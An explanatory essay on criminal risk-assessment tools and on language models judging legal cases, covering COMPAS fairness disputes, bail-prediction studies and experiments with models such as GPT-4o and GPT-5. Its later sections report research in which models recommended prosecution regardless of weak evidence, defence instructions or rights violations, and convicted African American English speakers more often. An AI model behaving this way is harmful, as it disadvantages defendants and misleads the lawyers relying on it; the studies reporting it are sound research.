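Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have been labelled low risk.

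Differences in criminal records explain only part of this. Among defendants with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge lowered that ratio to 1.72. Risk tools don't take race as an input, so the remaining gap presumably comes from other facts on the questionnaire.

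The developer, equivant, argued in its *Response to ProPublica* that ProPublica's error rates were the wrong measure because they take no account of the two groups' different base rates. In the company's view, the fair test is whether a label means the same thing for everyone. By ProPublica's own count, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with the higher-risk label were arrested again. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) also defended the tool in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, finding that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate. Chouldechova found the same in her own check, at least approximately.

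The racial gap remained when ProPublica raised the line for "higher risk" from 5, which some critics called too low, to 8. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to score 8 or more. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many people who were rearrested in its data, which raised the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This inflates the rearrest percentages in the table but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, because each of those is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

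ProPublica and Northpointe were both right about what they had measured. In Broward, people labelled high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race, which is what a judge reading the label wants to know. But a defendant who will not reoffend is concerned with his chance of being labelled high-risk anyway, and that depended heavily on race.

Both questions can reasonably be called questions of fairness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that if a score of 7 meant more danger in one group than in the other, judges would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently by race. They also note that when harmless people in one group get higher scores than harmless people in another, those with the higher scores have done nothing to warrant them.

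### Why no score can satisfy both sides

Chouldechova showed that the two measures are tied together by an equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the group's base rate and FPR is its false positive rate. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders labelled low risk. PPV, the *positive predictive value*, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.

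The equation comes from counting correct and wrong high-risk labels. The tool correctly labels a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group as high risk. For every correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the share of the group wrongly labelled high risk. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,200 people, and the base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.4 in group B.

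| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 600 | 480 |
| Do not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 390 | 312 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 260 | 208 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

People labelled high-risk reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the tool gives that label to the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who would not reoffend are about one and a half times as likely to be labelled high-risk in group A as in group B.

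Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores that have no cut-off. Suppose a score is calibrated in a group with base rate *p*, so that the group's average score is also *p*. Let *x* be the average score of people who won't reoffend and *y* the average score of those who will. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). If *x* and *y* are the same in two groups, *p* must be the same as well, unless x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction. A score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

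The equation shows that a tool that makes mistakes and meets Northpointe's test cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in groups with different base rates. It does not show that COMPAS is fair, or that a gap as large as Broward's was unavoidable. Better prediction would narrow the gap. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates in the example fall to 10% and about 7%.

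It rules out such a judge too, because the arithmetic is the same whether a label comes from software or from a person's hunch. Kleinberg and colleagues say their result covers human decision-makers. In New York bail cases, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull compared release rates for Black and white defendants of equal risk, which is close to the comparison ProPublica made for COMPAS. If base rates differ, even unprejudiced judges would show some gap on that measure. In Philadelphia and Miami, judges were found to accept more risk from borderline white defendants than from borderline Black ones. Different base rates don't excuse this as easily, because they don't give a judge a reason to apply a different standard at the borderline.

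Courts could still equalise the error rates, but they would have to give up something else. Chouldechova calculated that if the tool's false positive rate for Black defendants in Broward were lowered to the white rate, with the PPV also held at the white level, it would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the PPVs differ, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group. But then two people with the same score could get different labels because of their race, which fails a basic test of impartiality.

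How much the gap matters depends on what the label is used for. If a high-risk label adds a year to a sentence, the rates of 43% and 29% mean harmless people in group A serve about 1.7 months more on average than harmless people in group B. Chouldechova ran a similar exercise on the Broward data, using sentence ranges from Pennsylvania. Black defendants got longer hypothetical sentences whether or not they reoffended, except for the most serious charges, where the numbers were small. If the label brought help with housing or treatment instead, the people wrongly labelled low risk would lose out.

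Equal error rates can also be a misleading goal. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (Tolan, 2018) describes how arresting more innocent people could lower a group's false positive rate. In its example, if police arrested another 300 harmless people from group A and the tool labelled them all low risk, the group's rate would fall from 43% to 29%, the same as group B's. Nobody in group A would be better off, and 300 people would have been wrongly arrested.

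### When arrest records misstate crime

So far the calculations have treated a new arrest as if it were a new crime. Researchers call the recorded outcome the *label*, and the most serious objection to risk scores may be that the labels are biased.

Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people, and 400 people in each group will commit a crime. The police catch half of the offenders in group A, where they patrol heavily, but a quarter in group B. The records show 200 arrests in group A and 100 in group B. A tool built on these records will give group A an average risk of 20% and group B 10%, although the two groups are equally likely to offend.

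The tool can still be perfectly calibrated for arrests. If a person from A and a person from B both score 20%, but the police catch half of offenders like the first and only a quarter of offenders like the second, their chances of committing a crime are 40% and 80%. A judge who treats them alike is treating the person from A as twice as dangerous as he is, relative to the person from B. A validation study won't reveal this error, because it checks the scores against the same arrest records.

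Rearrest is an imperfect measure of reoffending, which weakens Northpointe's defence. Equal rearrest rates at each score mean equal danger only if police catch offenders in both groups equally often. ProPublica's figures are weaker too, because some of the people it counted as false positives may have committed crimes that nobody solved. Chouldechova accepts that her own findings could be misleading for this reason. Rearrests could even understate offending in neighbourhoods that police neglect, if they solve fewer crimes there.

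Nobody knows how large the distortion is, because measuring it would require a record of the crimes that police missed. ProPublica cites research with hints on both sides. A 2013 review of the Level of Service Inventory, another widely used score, found racial differences more consistently in the United States than in Canada, and suggested that bias in the justice system might be distorting the measure of reoffending. In a 2016 study of about 34,000 federal offenders, Skeem and Lowenkamp found higher average scores among Black offenders but concluded that bias wasn't the cause.

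The same problem affects much of the research on making algorithms fair. Computer scientists often test their methods on ProPublica's COMPAS data, and *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) shows that such pretrial data can contain many measurement biases and errors. A method that equalises error rates on this data may not do so in a real court.

### Accuracy across racial groups

A tool could also predict worse for one group than for another. In Broward, the tool predicted about equally well for white and Black defendants, at least by the usual measure. ProPublica calculated concordance, which is close to the AUC but also takes account of how soon people reoffend, and got 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants. Northpointe's earlier study had found 69% and 67%. But white defendants with high scores were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as those with low scores, compared with 2.99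 times for Black defendants, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A tool can have similar AUCs for two groups but very different false positive rates, because the AUC measures how well it ranks people within a group and the false positive rate is the share of harmless people who score above the cut-off. COMPAS is not the only tool with such a gap. ProPublica describes a 2006 study of 532 men on a work-release programme, in which a version of the Level of Service Inventory wrongly classed 42.7% of Black men as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white men and 25% of Hispanic men.

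There is little evidence on how well most risk tools predict for each racial group. Desmarais and Singh examined 19 American tools in 2013 and found that most had been through only one or two validation studies in the United States, often conducted by the tools' developers. Asked about research on racial bias, Desmarais told ProPublica that "the data do not exist". The overall AUCs that Desmarais and colleagues reported for six pretrial tools in 2021 don't show whether the tools predict equally well for different groups. Another review, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 for nine sentencing tools in studies of more than 500 people. Their own review of research up to 2025 concludes that the tools have real predictive power but that the evidence for it is more limited than people sometimes assume.

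## How judges and algorithms are compared, and which predicts better

Psychologists compared experts with formulas long before courts used today's risk scores. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether clinicians who weigh the facts about a person predict better than a formula that gives the same facts fixed weights. He argued that evidence should settle the question, and the studies available at the time mostly favoured the formula or showed a tie. A meta-analysis of 136 such comparisons by Grove and colleagues in 2000 found that formulas usually did at least as well as experts, and that experts seldom did clearly better. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) cites this work as extensive evidence that statistical models predict better than people.

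A formula can predict better than an expert without especially well-chosen weights, because it has none of the noise that caused most of the error among the four sentencing judges in the earlier example. An expert may understand the facts better and still predict less accurately, because he or she weighs them differently from one case to the next.

Meehl also described a situation in which a person should predict better than a formula. Suppose a formula based on a man's habits gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore that prediction. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data, but a person sees at once that this one matters. A judge might similarly learn that a defendant has bought a one-way ticket abroad, or that he will be in hospital until the trial.

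This exception helps judges only if they can tell a real broken-leg case from one where a fact merely feels important. A judge who finds an exception in every third case is probably reacting to ordinary facts, many of which the formula already includes.

### What court records leave out

Comparing a judge with an algorithm is easy when every outcome is known. In bail cases, though, nobody finds out what detained defendants would have done if released, which is called the selective labels problem. For example, a judge might release 70 of 100 defendants, 14 of whom then miss court or commit a crime. An algorithm might also release 70, but include some whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how many of those would have missed court or committed a crime.

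| | Judge released | Judge detained |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm would release | 50, of whom 5 failed | 20, outcome unknown |
| Algorithm would detain | 20, of whom 9 failed | 10, outcome unknown |

The algorithm's total is 5 failures if none of the 20 people in the top right cell would have failed, and 25 if all of them would have. The judge's total of 14 lies between the two, so we can't tell from the records alone which did better. Switching to the algorithm means jailing 20 people whom the judge released, 9 of whom failed, and releasing 20 whom the judge jailed. This is an improvement only if fewer than 9 of the people the judge jailed would have failed.

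The failure rate among released people with the same recorded facts may not apply to the 20 people the judge detained, because the judge may have detained them for something that isn't in the records, such as a threat in the courtroom to leave the state. If 15% of the released people failed, applying that rate to the 20 gives 3 failures and brings the algorithm's total to 8, well below the judge's. But if half of the 20 would have failed, the algorithm's total is 15, which is higher than the judge's.

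Researchers have proposed many ways to fill in the missing outcomes. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) applies five of them to models that predict missed court dates, and points out that all such methods depend on assumptions nobody can verify. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes learning from human experts when they are very confident and from recorded outcomes otherwise. This is sensible if the experts are right when they are confident, but if they share a prejudice, the model will learn it.

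The gap affects how a tool is built as well as how it is tested. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that earlier bail decisions hide some of the outcomes that risk tools are supposed to predict. A developer who has only the records of released defendants knows least about the kinds of people judges nearly always detain.

Comparison is also difficult because judges may have aims besides accurate prediction. A judge might release a woman with a 40% risk of missing court because she looks after three small children, and detain a man with a 20% risk because his alleged victim lives next door. If researchers count only missed court dates, both decisions look like mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the *omitted payoff* problem, and it is worst in sentencing.

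### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to overcome both obstacles. It used records of 758,027 bail decisions in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Its algorithm, gradient boosted trees, builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The algorithm used only information that judges also had at the hearing.

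The researchers chose bail partly because the law limited what judges could consider. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges were supposed to look only at the risk of flight or rearrest, which left less room for other aims. The study's headline results refer to "crime", but the main measure was failure to appear in court, which is much less alarming than a robbery. Failure to appear is in one respect a better outcome to study, because it depends less than an arrest does on where the police patrol.

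To deal with selective labels, the researchers compared lenient and strict judges, who received cases roughly at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 85 of 100 defendants, of whom 20 fail. A strict judge with the same mix of cases releases 70, of whom 14 fail. The strict judge's 15 extra detentions prevented 6 failures.

The algorithm then chooses which 15 of the lenient judge's 85 released defendants to detain. If 9 of those 15 failed, detaining all 15 would leave 11 failures among the remaining 70, which is 3 fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number of people in jail. This comparison doesn't require guessing how detained people would have behaved, because the outcomes of all 85 defendants are on record.

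The algorithm's result in this comparison depends partly on the lenient judge, who has already detained 15 people, perhaps a few of them because of facts missing from the records. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm chose from all 100, researchers must assume how those 15 would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues had no outcomes for people whom even the most lenient judges detained, so they ran their simulation under several assumptions about how much unrecorded facts had influenced those detentions.

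In the simulations, the algorithm could reduce failures by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing failures. A city couldn't get both reductions in full, but it could get a smaller reduction in each. Both figures assume that judges would always follow the algorithm.

The judges in the study released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges detained more people from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than mainly the riskiest. Judges also seemed to pay too much attention to the current charge. They were most likely to release high-risk people when the charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous.

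Perhaps the most telling result comes from a model trained to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. Releasing people according to this model would have reduced failures more than the real judges did. The model's only information about risk came from the judges' own habits, and its main advantage was that it applied those habits consistently. So when judges departed from their usual pattern, they seem on average to have made worse predictions, and many of the special reasons they saw for doing so can't have been valid.

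Judges' use of the current charge can be read more charitably. A judge who detains a low-risk person accused of a serious crime might know that the risk is low but think that a failure in such a case would be especially bad. Kleinberg and colleagues found that concern for a defendant's job or marriage could not explain away the algorithm's advantage, but no study can test every motive a judge might have.

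The algorithm could achieve its gains while also reducing racial disparities in detention. This is less surprising given that Arnold and colleagues found that judges in the same city released white defendants more often than Black defendants of equal risk. The result shows that more accurate prediction need not require jailing more Black defendants. It doesn't show that the algorithm's errors fell equally on every group, which differences in base rates would usually prevent.

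### Which judges make mistakes, and which decisions to automate

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, returned to the New York records and asked whether a judge who predicted accurately could have made the same decisions. Without further assumptions, the answer is always yes. Every pattern of releases is consistent with accurate prediction if any fact about a defendant might change how much a judge minds jailing that person, or if the detained defendants might have behaved in any way at all had they been released.

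Rambachan therefore makes two assumptions. The first is that judges may apply different standards to people of different races and ages, for example, but use other facts, such as earlier missed hearings, only to assess risk. The second is that cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, so lenient judges' results can be used to estimate a limit on how badly a strict judge's detainees could have behaved if released.

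This example uses invented numbers to show how the test works. A strict judge releases 80 of 100 low-risk defendants of one race and age group, and 7 of them fail. Lenient judges with the same mix of cases release 95 of 100, and 10 fail. Even if the 5 they detained would all have failed, the total would be 15 in 100. Subtracting the strict judge's 7 failures leaves at most 8 of that judge's 20 detainees, or 40%, who would have failed. The strict judge also releases some high-risk defendants of the same race and age group, and half of them fail.

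This judge is releasing people with a 50% failure rate while jailing people whose rate is at most 40%. That makes no sense however strict the judge wants to be, and secret knowledge about the defendants can't explain it either. A judge who used such knowledge well would release the people below some level of risk and detain those above it, so the released group could not be riskier than the detained one.

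In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied this test to the 25 judges with the most cases, who had handled 243,118 between them. At least 20% of these judges, or five of the 25, made systematic mistakes in predicting who would miss court. The 20% is a share of judges, not of cases decided wrongly. The test catches only mistakes that no permitted motive or private information could explain, so the other judges may also have predicted badly.

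The judges who failed the test underreacted to risk, treating people with very low and very high risk as more alike than they were. Similarly, release rates in the New York study hardly changed as risk rose from 48% to 75%.

The result still depends on the assumption about motives, as Rambachan and Ludwig stress. Consider a single parent whose unreliable childcare isn't in the records. It makes her more likely to miss court, but it also gives the judge a good reason not to jail her. If many defendants are like her, a considerate judge could look like one who can't predict. The researchers varied which recorded facts could affect the judges' standards and got similar results, but unrecorded facts like this one could still distort the result.

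Rambachan then simulated replacing judges with an algorithm that averages two statistical models. The simulation scored the results on a weighted average of missed court dates and detentions, and assumed the worst that the data allowed about people whose behaviour was unknown. Automating only the decisions at the two ends of the risk range, where judges made systematic mistakes, never made the outcome worse and improved it by up to 20%. When the algorithm decided every case, the outcome depended on the weights, and under some it was up to 25% worse than under the judges.

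The likely reason is that the judges' extra information matters more in the middle of the range. A defendant with a very high score would probably be a bad risk whatever the judge had noticed in court, but when the score is middling, an unrecorded fact can easily change which decision is right. Some judges seem to have such useful information. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations and found that some did better than the recommendations.

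The 25% loss is a worst case. The New York study's simulations suggest that replacing judges' predictions entirely might work well, but that conclusion requires stronger assumptions. According to Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that all judges weigh errors in the same way for every kind of defendant, and that no judge has better private information than another. Anyone who finds these assumptions reasonable can support replacing judges' predictions for all defendants. Even without them, there is good evidence for using an algorithm to check judges' decisions about the defendants with the highest and lowest scores.

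### Lay people against risk tools

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of missing outcomes, because researchers can limit the sample to defendants whose later behaviour is known. Researchers can also ask people directly for a prediction, so other aims don't affect their answers.

In 2018 Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online, most with little or no experience of criminal justice, and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from the Broward County data. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

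Dressel and Farid's result embarrassed the makers of risk tools, and it could also affect whether American courts admit expert testimony based on those tools. The courts admit expert testimony only if it helps the judge or jury beyond what ordinary people could work out for themselves. According to *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, several commentators have used the result to argue that risk tools are no more accurate than lay people.

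But the experiment made the task unusually easy for its participants. They saw only a few facts, nearly all useful, and learned after each prediction whether they had been right. Real judges have to sort through long files and often never learn what became of the people they released or jailed. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and varied these conditions. Their 645 participants made 32,250 predictions, and the researchers chose at random who would get feedback.

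The original result held up with the original data and feedback. Participants were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65% and a simple statistical model built by the researchers 68%. Without feedback, the participants' accuracy fell only to 62%. Nearly half the defendants in these data had been rearrested, so somebody who assumed that about half would reoffend was close to the actual rate.

The participants did much worse when predicting rearrest for a violent crime, which happened to only 11% of defendants. COMPAS and the researchers' model were both right 89% of the time, while participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and only 60% without it. Participants consistently overestimated the danger, although the instructions repeatedly gave the true base rate. Feedback seems to have helped by slowly teaching them that most people don't reoffend violently.

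The software's 89% accuracy is unimpressive, because predicting that no defendant would be rearrested for violence would also have been right 89% of the time. A fairer test is whether people and tools can pick out the riskier defendants, whatever they think the overall level of risk is. Lin and colleagues tested this on two other groups of offenders, from a midwestern and a southwestern state, who had been scored with the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R). Some participants saw the usual five facts about each offender, while others saw those and ten more, on subjects such as work, education and drug use.

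With five facts, participants generally ranked offenders about as well as the statistical methods. Having fifteen facts instead of five improved the researchers' model but hardly helped the participants. The table shows the share of reoffenders ranked in the riskiest half of the group when participants had all fifteen facts and no feedback. A randomly chosen half would include about 50% of reoffenders.

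| Group | Participants | LSI-R | Researchers' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwestern state (29% reoffended) | 57% | 62% | 66% |
| Southwestern state (9% reoffended) | 58% | 74% | 80% |

Dressel and Farid's tie seems to depend on how little information people had to weigh. When age and past offences carry most of the information, attentive people can use them about as well as a formula can. People predict less accurately than formulas when they have more facts to combine and nobody tells them when they are wrong, and both conditions are normal in court.

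Neither experiment tested judges. Experienced judges may know more about base rates than people recruited online, and they meet the defendant, while the participants saw only recorded facts. The participants could not consider a rare fact that should override the usual prediction unless the database had a column for it. On the other hand, Lin and colleagues gave their participants only consistent and relevant information. A real case file also contains victim statements, lawyers' arguments and other material that can mislead, so these experiments may overstate the accuracy of human judgement as well as understate it.

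### Research models and the tools that courts use

Judges in the city never consulted the algorithm in the New York study. The city's courts now use a Release Assessment, which assigns points and estimates how likely a person is to return to court. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) lists its three possible recommendations: release without bail, consider all options, or no recommendation for release without bail. A validation study has tested whether the tool predicts, but that doesn't show whether it predicts better than the city's judges. New York also changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so it is unclear how far the earlier study's results, from 2008 to 2013, still apply to the judges.

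The evidence on tools in actual use is less favourable. In a Wisconsin trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that the PSA's recommendations tended to be harsher than the judges' decisions and, on their own, produced more false positives. Some of that harshness may come from the local table that turns scores into release conditions rather than from the scores, in which case a court could keep the scores and rewrite the table.

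Virginia introduced a risk tool in 2003 to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's advice. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have risen slightly. A legislature might well choose that trade-off, but it doesn't show that the tool predicted better than the judges. The simulation also assumed that imprisoned people would have behaved like released people with the same score, which can make an algorithm look better than it is.

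Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods, so courts do not necessarily need more advanced software. The model from Lin and colleagues that beat the LSI-R was a logistic regression, the same kind of method that seems to be behind the PSA. It probably did better partly because they had fitted it to the population they were studying, whereas courts often use a tool developed elsewhere. The New York algorithm had the same advantage.

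A vendor who cites the New York results to sell a county a nine-item checklist is therefore citing evidence about a different tool. The comparisons do give the county good reason to doubt that its judges rank defendants well without help, especially at the extremes. But the county can only learn whether this checklist would do better if someone compares it, using the county's cut-offs, with the county's own judges.

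## How even-handed language models are when asked to judge

A county can compare a checklist with its judges because it later learns which defendants missed court. People usually ask language models questions for which no later event will show whether the answer was right. In a 2024 criminal case, the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked several models what "physically restrained" ordinarily means. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) describes how the lawyer Adam Unikowsky has given entire case files to a model called Claude and asked it to write the court's opinion.

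### How a model gets from a file to a verdict

If a prosecutor pastes a case file into a language model and asks it to rate the suspect's guilt from 1 to 10, the software splits the text into short pieces. It then uses a very large set of numbers that the developer fixed during training to calculate how probable each possible next piece is. The result might be 50% for "6", 30% for "7" and 20% spread over everything else. The program picks one at random in roughly those proportions. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks an unlikely one. To write a whole judgment, the program adds each chosen piece to the text and repeats the process until the judgment is complete.

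A checklist gives a pending charge the same points every time, but the weight a language model gives it depends on all the surrounding text. Rewording or rearranging a file can therefore change the verdict even though the facts are the same. Running the same file twice can also give two different answers.

When researchers have no outcomes to check a model's judgements against, they can ask it a question with a settled legal answer, or change an irrelevant detail and see whether its verdict changes. A model could do well on both tests and still be very bad at telling whether a witness is lying.

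### Precedent and sympathy

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) combined the two tests. It repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in place of the judges. The case was a simulated appeal by a defendant in an international war crimes trial. Its four versions varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

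Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment ruled much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran rewrote the instructions to try to make the model rule more like a judge, but this did not work. Only about eight judges can have seen each version, so the size of the effect on the judges is uncertain.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on a more everyday problem that 61 federal judges had already faced in an experiment. Two people who live in one state have a car accident in another, and the court must decide which state's law applies. Klerman and Spamann designed the experiment to find out whether open-ended standards let judges decide in biased ways, as they explained on the blog Conflict of Laws.

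In some versions the court was in Wyoming, where a fixed rule makes courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In others it was in South Dakota, where courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The experimenters took that to be the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which side was more sympathetic.

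Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the study, gives the share of decisions that followed the law:

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% |

All of these models date from 2025, but two did no better than the judges, so it makes little sense to ask how "AI" performs on this task without naming a model. Sympathy had no significant effect on either GPT-5 or the judges here, so the judges' tendency to favour a sympathetic party in the war crimes case may not extend to other kinds of dispute.

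The experiment's design may explain part of the judges' low score of 52%. "Most significant relationship" is open-ended, and a judge who disagreed with the experimenters' reading of it counted as wrong. The experiment also can't fully separate the form of the law from its content. As the French report *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* explains, some judges may have preferred one state's law because they thought it gave a better result. Klerman and Spamann published their experiment in 2024, so GPT-5 could have encountered the expected answers in training, but that can't fully explain its score if GPT-4.1 had the same opportunity and still scored 50%.

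Models did much worse on a longer and more realistic task. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave several of them the qualifying exam for the Polish board that hears appeals over public contracts, and experienced board members and judges marked the answers. Factual correctness averaged 72%, but accuracy of legal reasoning was below 40%. The examiners found basic errors of legal logic and procedure in answers that looked sound at a glance. Grades from another language model differed substantially from the examiners' grades. The failed exam doesn't contradict the perfect score, because choosing between two states' laws is a much narrower task than writing a judgment.

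### The order of the evidence

A fair verdict shouldn't depend on which side's evidence comes first. Suppose the odds of guilt start even, the incriminating evidence multiplies them by 4 and the exonerating evidence halves them. The odds end at 2 to 1 in favour of guilt in either order. Order shouldn't matter even when one piece of evidence, A, changes the meaning of another, B, because the chance of A times the chance of B given A always equals the chance of B times the chance of A given B.

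Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, on simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each case had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, and the researchers varied which came last. Each model gave 720 final ratings, from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In about half the trials, the researchers also asked for a provisional rating after the first part. For comparison, they used ratings from an earlier experiment with 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people with no legal background.

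| Who rated | Provisional rating first? | Incriminating part first | Incriminating part last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

These are raw averages, and the mix of cases differed slightly between conditions by chance. After adjusting for that, the researchers still found an order effect in both models and in people. GPT-4o was about as sensitive to order as people were, and GPT-5.2 was much less sensitive. In a real case file, the order of the documents may depend only on how a clerk scanned them.

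Giving a provisional rating raised GPT-4o's final guilt rating whether the incriminating or the exonerating part came last. By contrast, people who gave one moved further towards whatever they read last, so it helped the defendant when the exonerating part came last. GPT-5.2's ratings rose mainly when the incriminating part came last. This could matter in an office that uses a model to screen cases and later asks it, in the same conversation, for a full review. Bessis and colleagues suggest that the model may be anchoring on its own earlier answer, but they can't confirm this with their design.

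They also tested whether three instructions would reduce these effects: to act as an impartial legal expert, to reason carefully, and to be ready to justify the rating from details of the case. The instruction to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points but did not reliably change GPT-5.2's. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased its order effect by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it. None of the instructions removed the effect from either model.

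The study covers only two models from one company, and the human participants presumably read the cases in Polish while the models read English translations. The drop between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 suggests that developers can reduce the problem, but newer models would need to be tested to see how much of it remains.

### A default towards prosecution

Prosecutors are more likely than judges to adopt these models, because they handle many cases and each one requires writing. Some American district attorneys' offices already run police files through software from the Computational Policy Lab, a research group. When Law360 described it, the software used a version of GPT-4 to analyse statements from officers, suspects and witnesses.

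Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, tested how a model might influence a prosecutor's office. They gave a widely used ChatGPT model real police reports of common low-level offences and had it write more than 140,000 legal memos. They expected to find racial bias, but the more basic problem was that the model systematically recommended prosecution. It did so even when the evidence was minimal, the instructions asked for a defence perspective, or the police had clearly violated the suspect's constitutional rights.

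This may be partly because a police report is one side's account, written by someone who thought the arrest was justified. A model that takes it at face value will tend to recommend charges. But that doesn't explain the memos on reports that themselves showed obvious constitutional violations. A busy prosecutor who starts from a draft recommending charges may also find it harder to decide against them, which is the danger Pulvino and colleagues stress.

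Language models can learn to spot illegal police conduct. In *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi gave several models extra training on 41,332 police stops from 2012 to 2023 that lawyers had already classified. The best, a version of GPT-4.1, identified illegal stops with over 90% accuracy. It was right on 95% of the 85% of stops where it was most confident. If its overall accuracy was close to 90%, the model was right on only about six in ten of the remaining stops, so a lawyer would still have to read those. The accuracy figure would also be less impressive if most stops were legal.

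Abrams and Choi trained their model on thousands of lawyers' answers to one narrow question, whereas Pulvino and colleagues asked a general-purpose model to write a memo. An office that buys a drafting tool therefore can't assume the tool will detect an unlawful search just because a specially trained model did.

An earlier experiment did find racial bias that would be easy to miss. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to GPT-4 short texts in African American English or Standard American English, without mentioning race. In hypothetical trials, the models convicted speakers of African American English about 69% of the time and speakers of Standard American English about 62%. For murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment about 28% of the time for speakers of African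 American English and 23% for speakers of Standard American English. But when the researchers asked directly about Black people, the more recent models gave mostly favourable descriptions.

Developers have since replaced those models, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to the ones on sale in 2026. The method is still useful because a tester who changes only the defendant's stated race could find no bias in a model that reacts to how the defendant speaks. This matters because police interviews and witness statements are full of people's own words.

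### Whether formal consistency is impartiality

Lawyers call a judge who applies the rules strictly a *formalist*, and one who also responds to fairness or the likely consequences a *realist*. Posner and Saran describe GPT-4o as a formalist, but whether that makes it a better judge depends on one's view of a judge's role.

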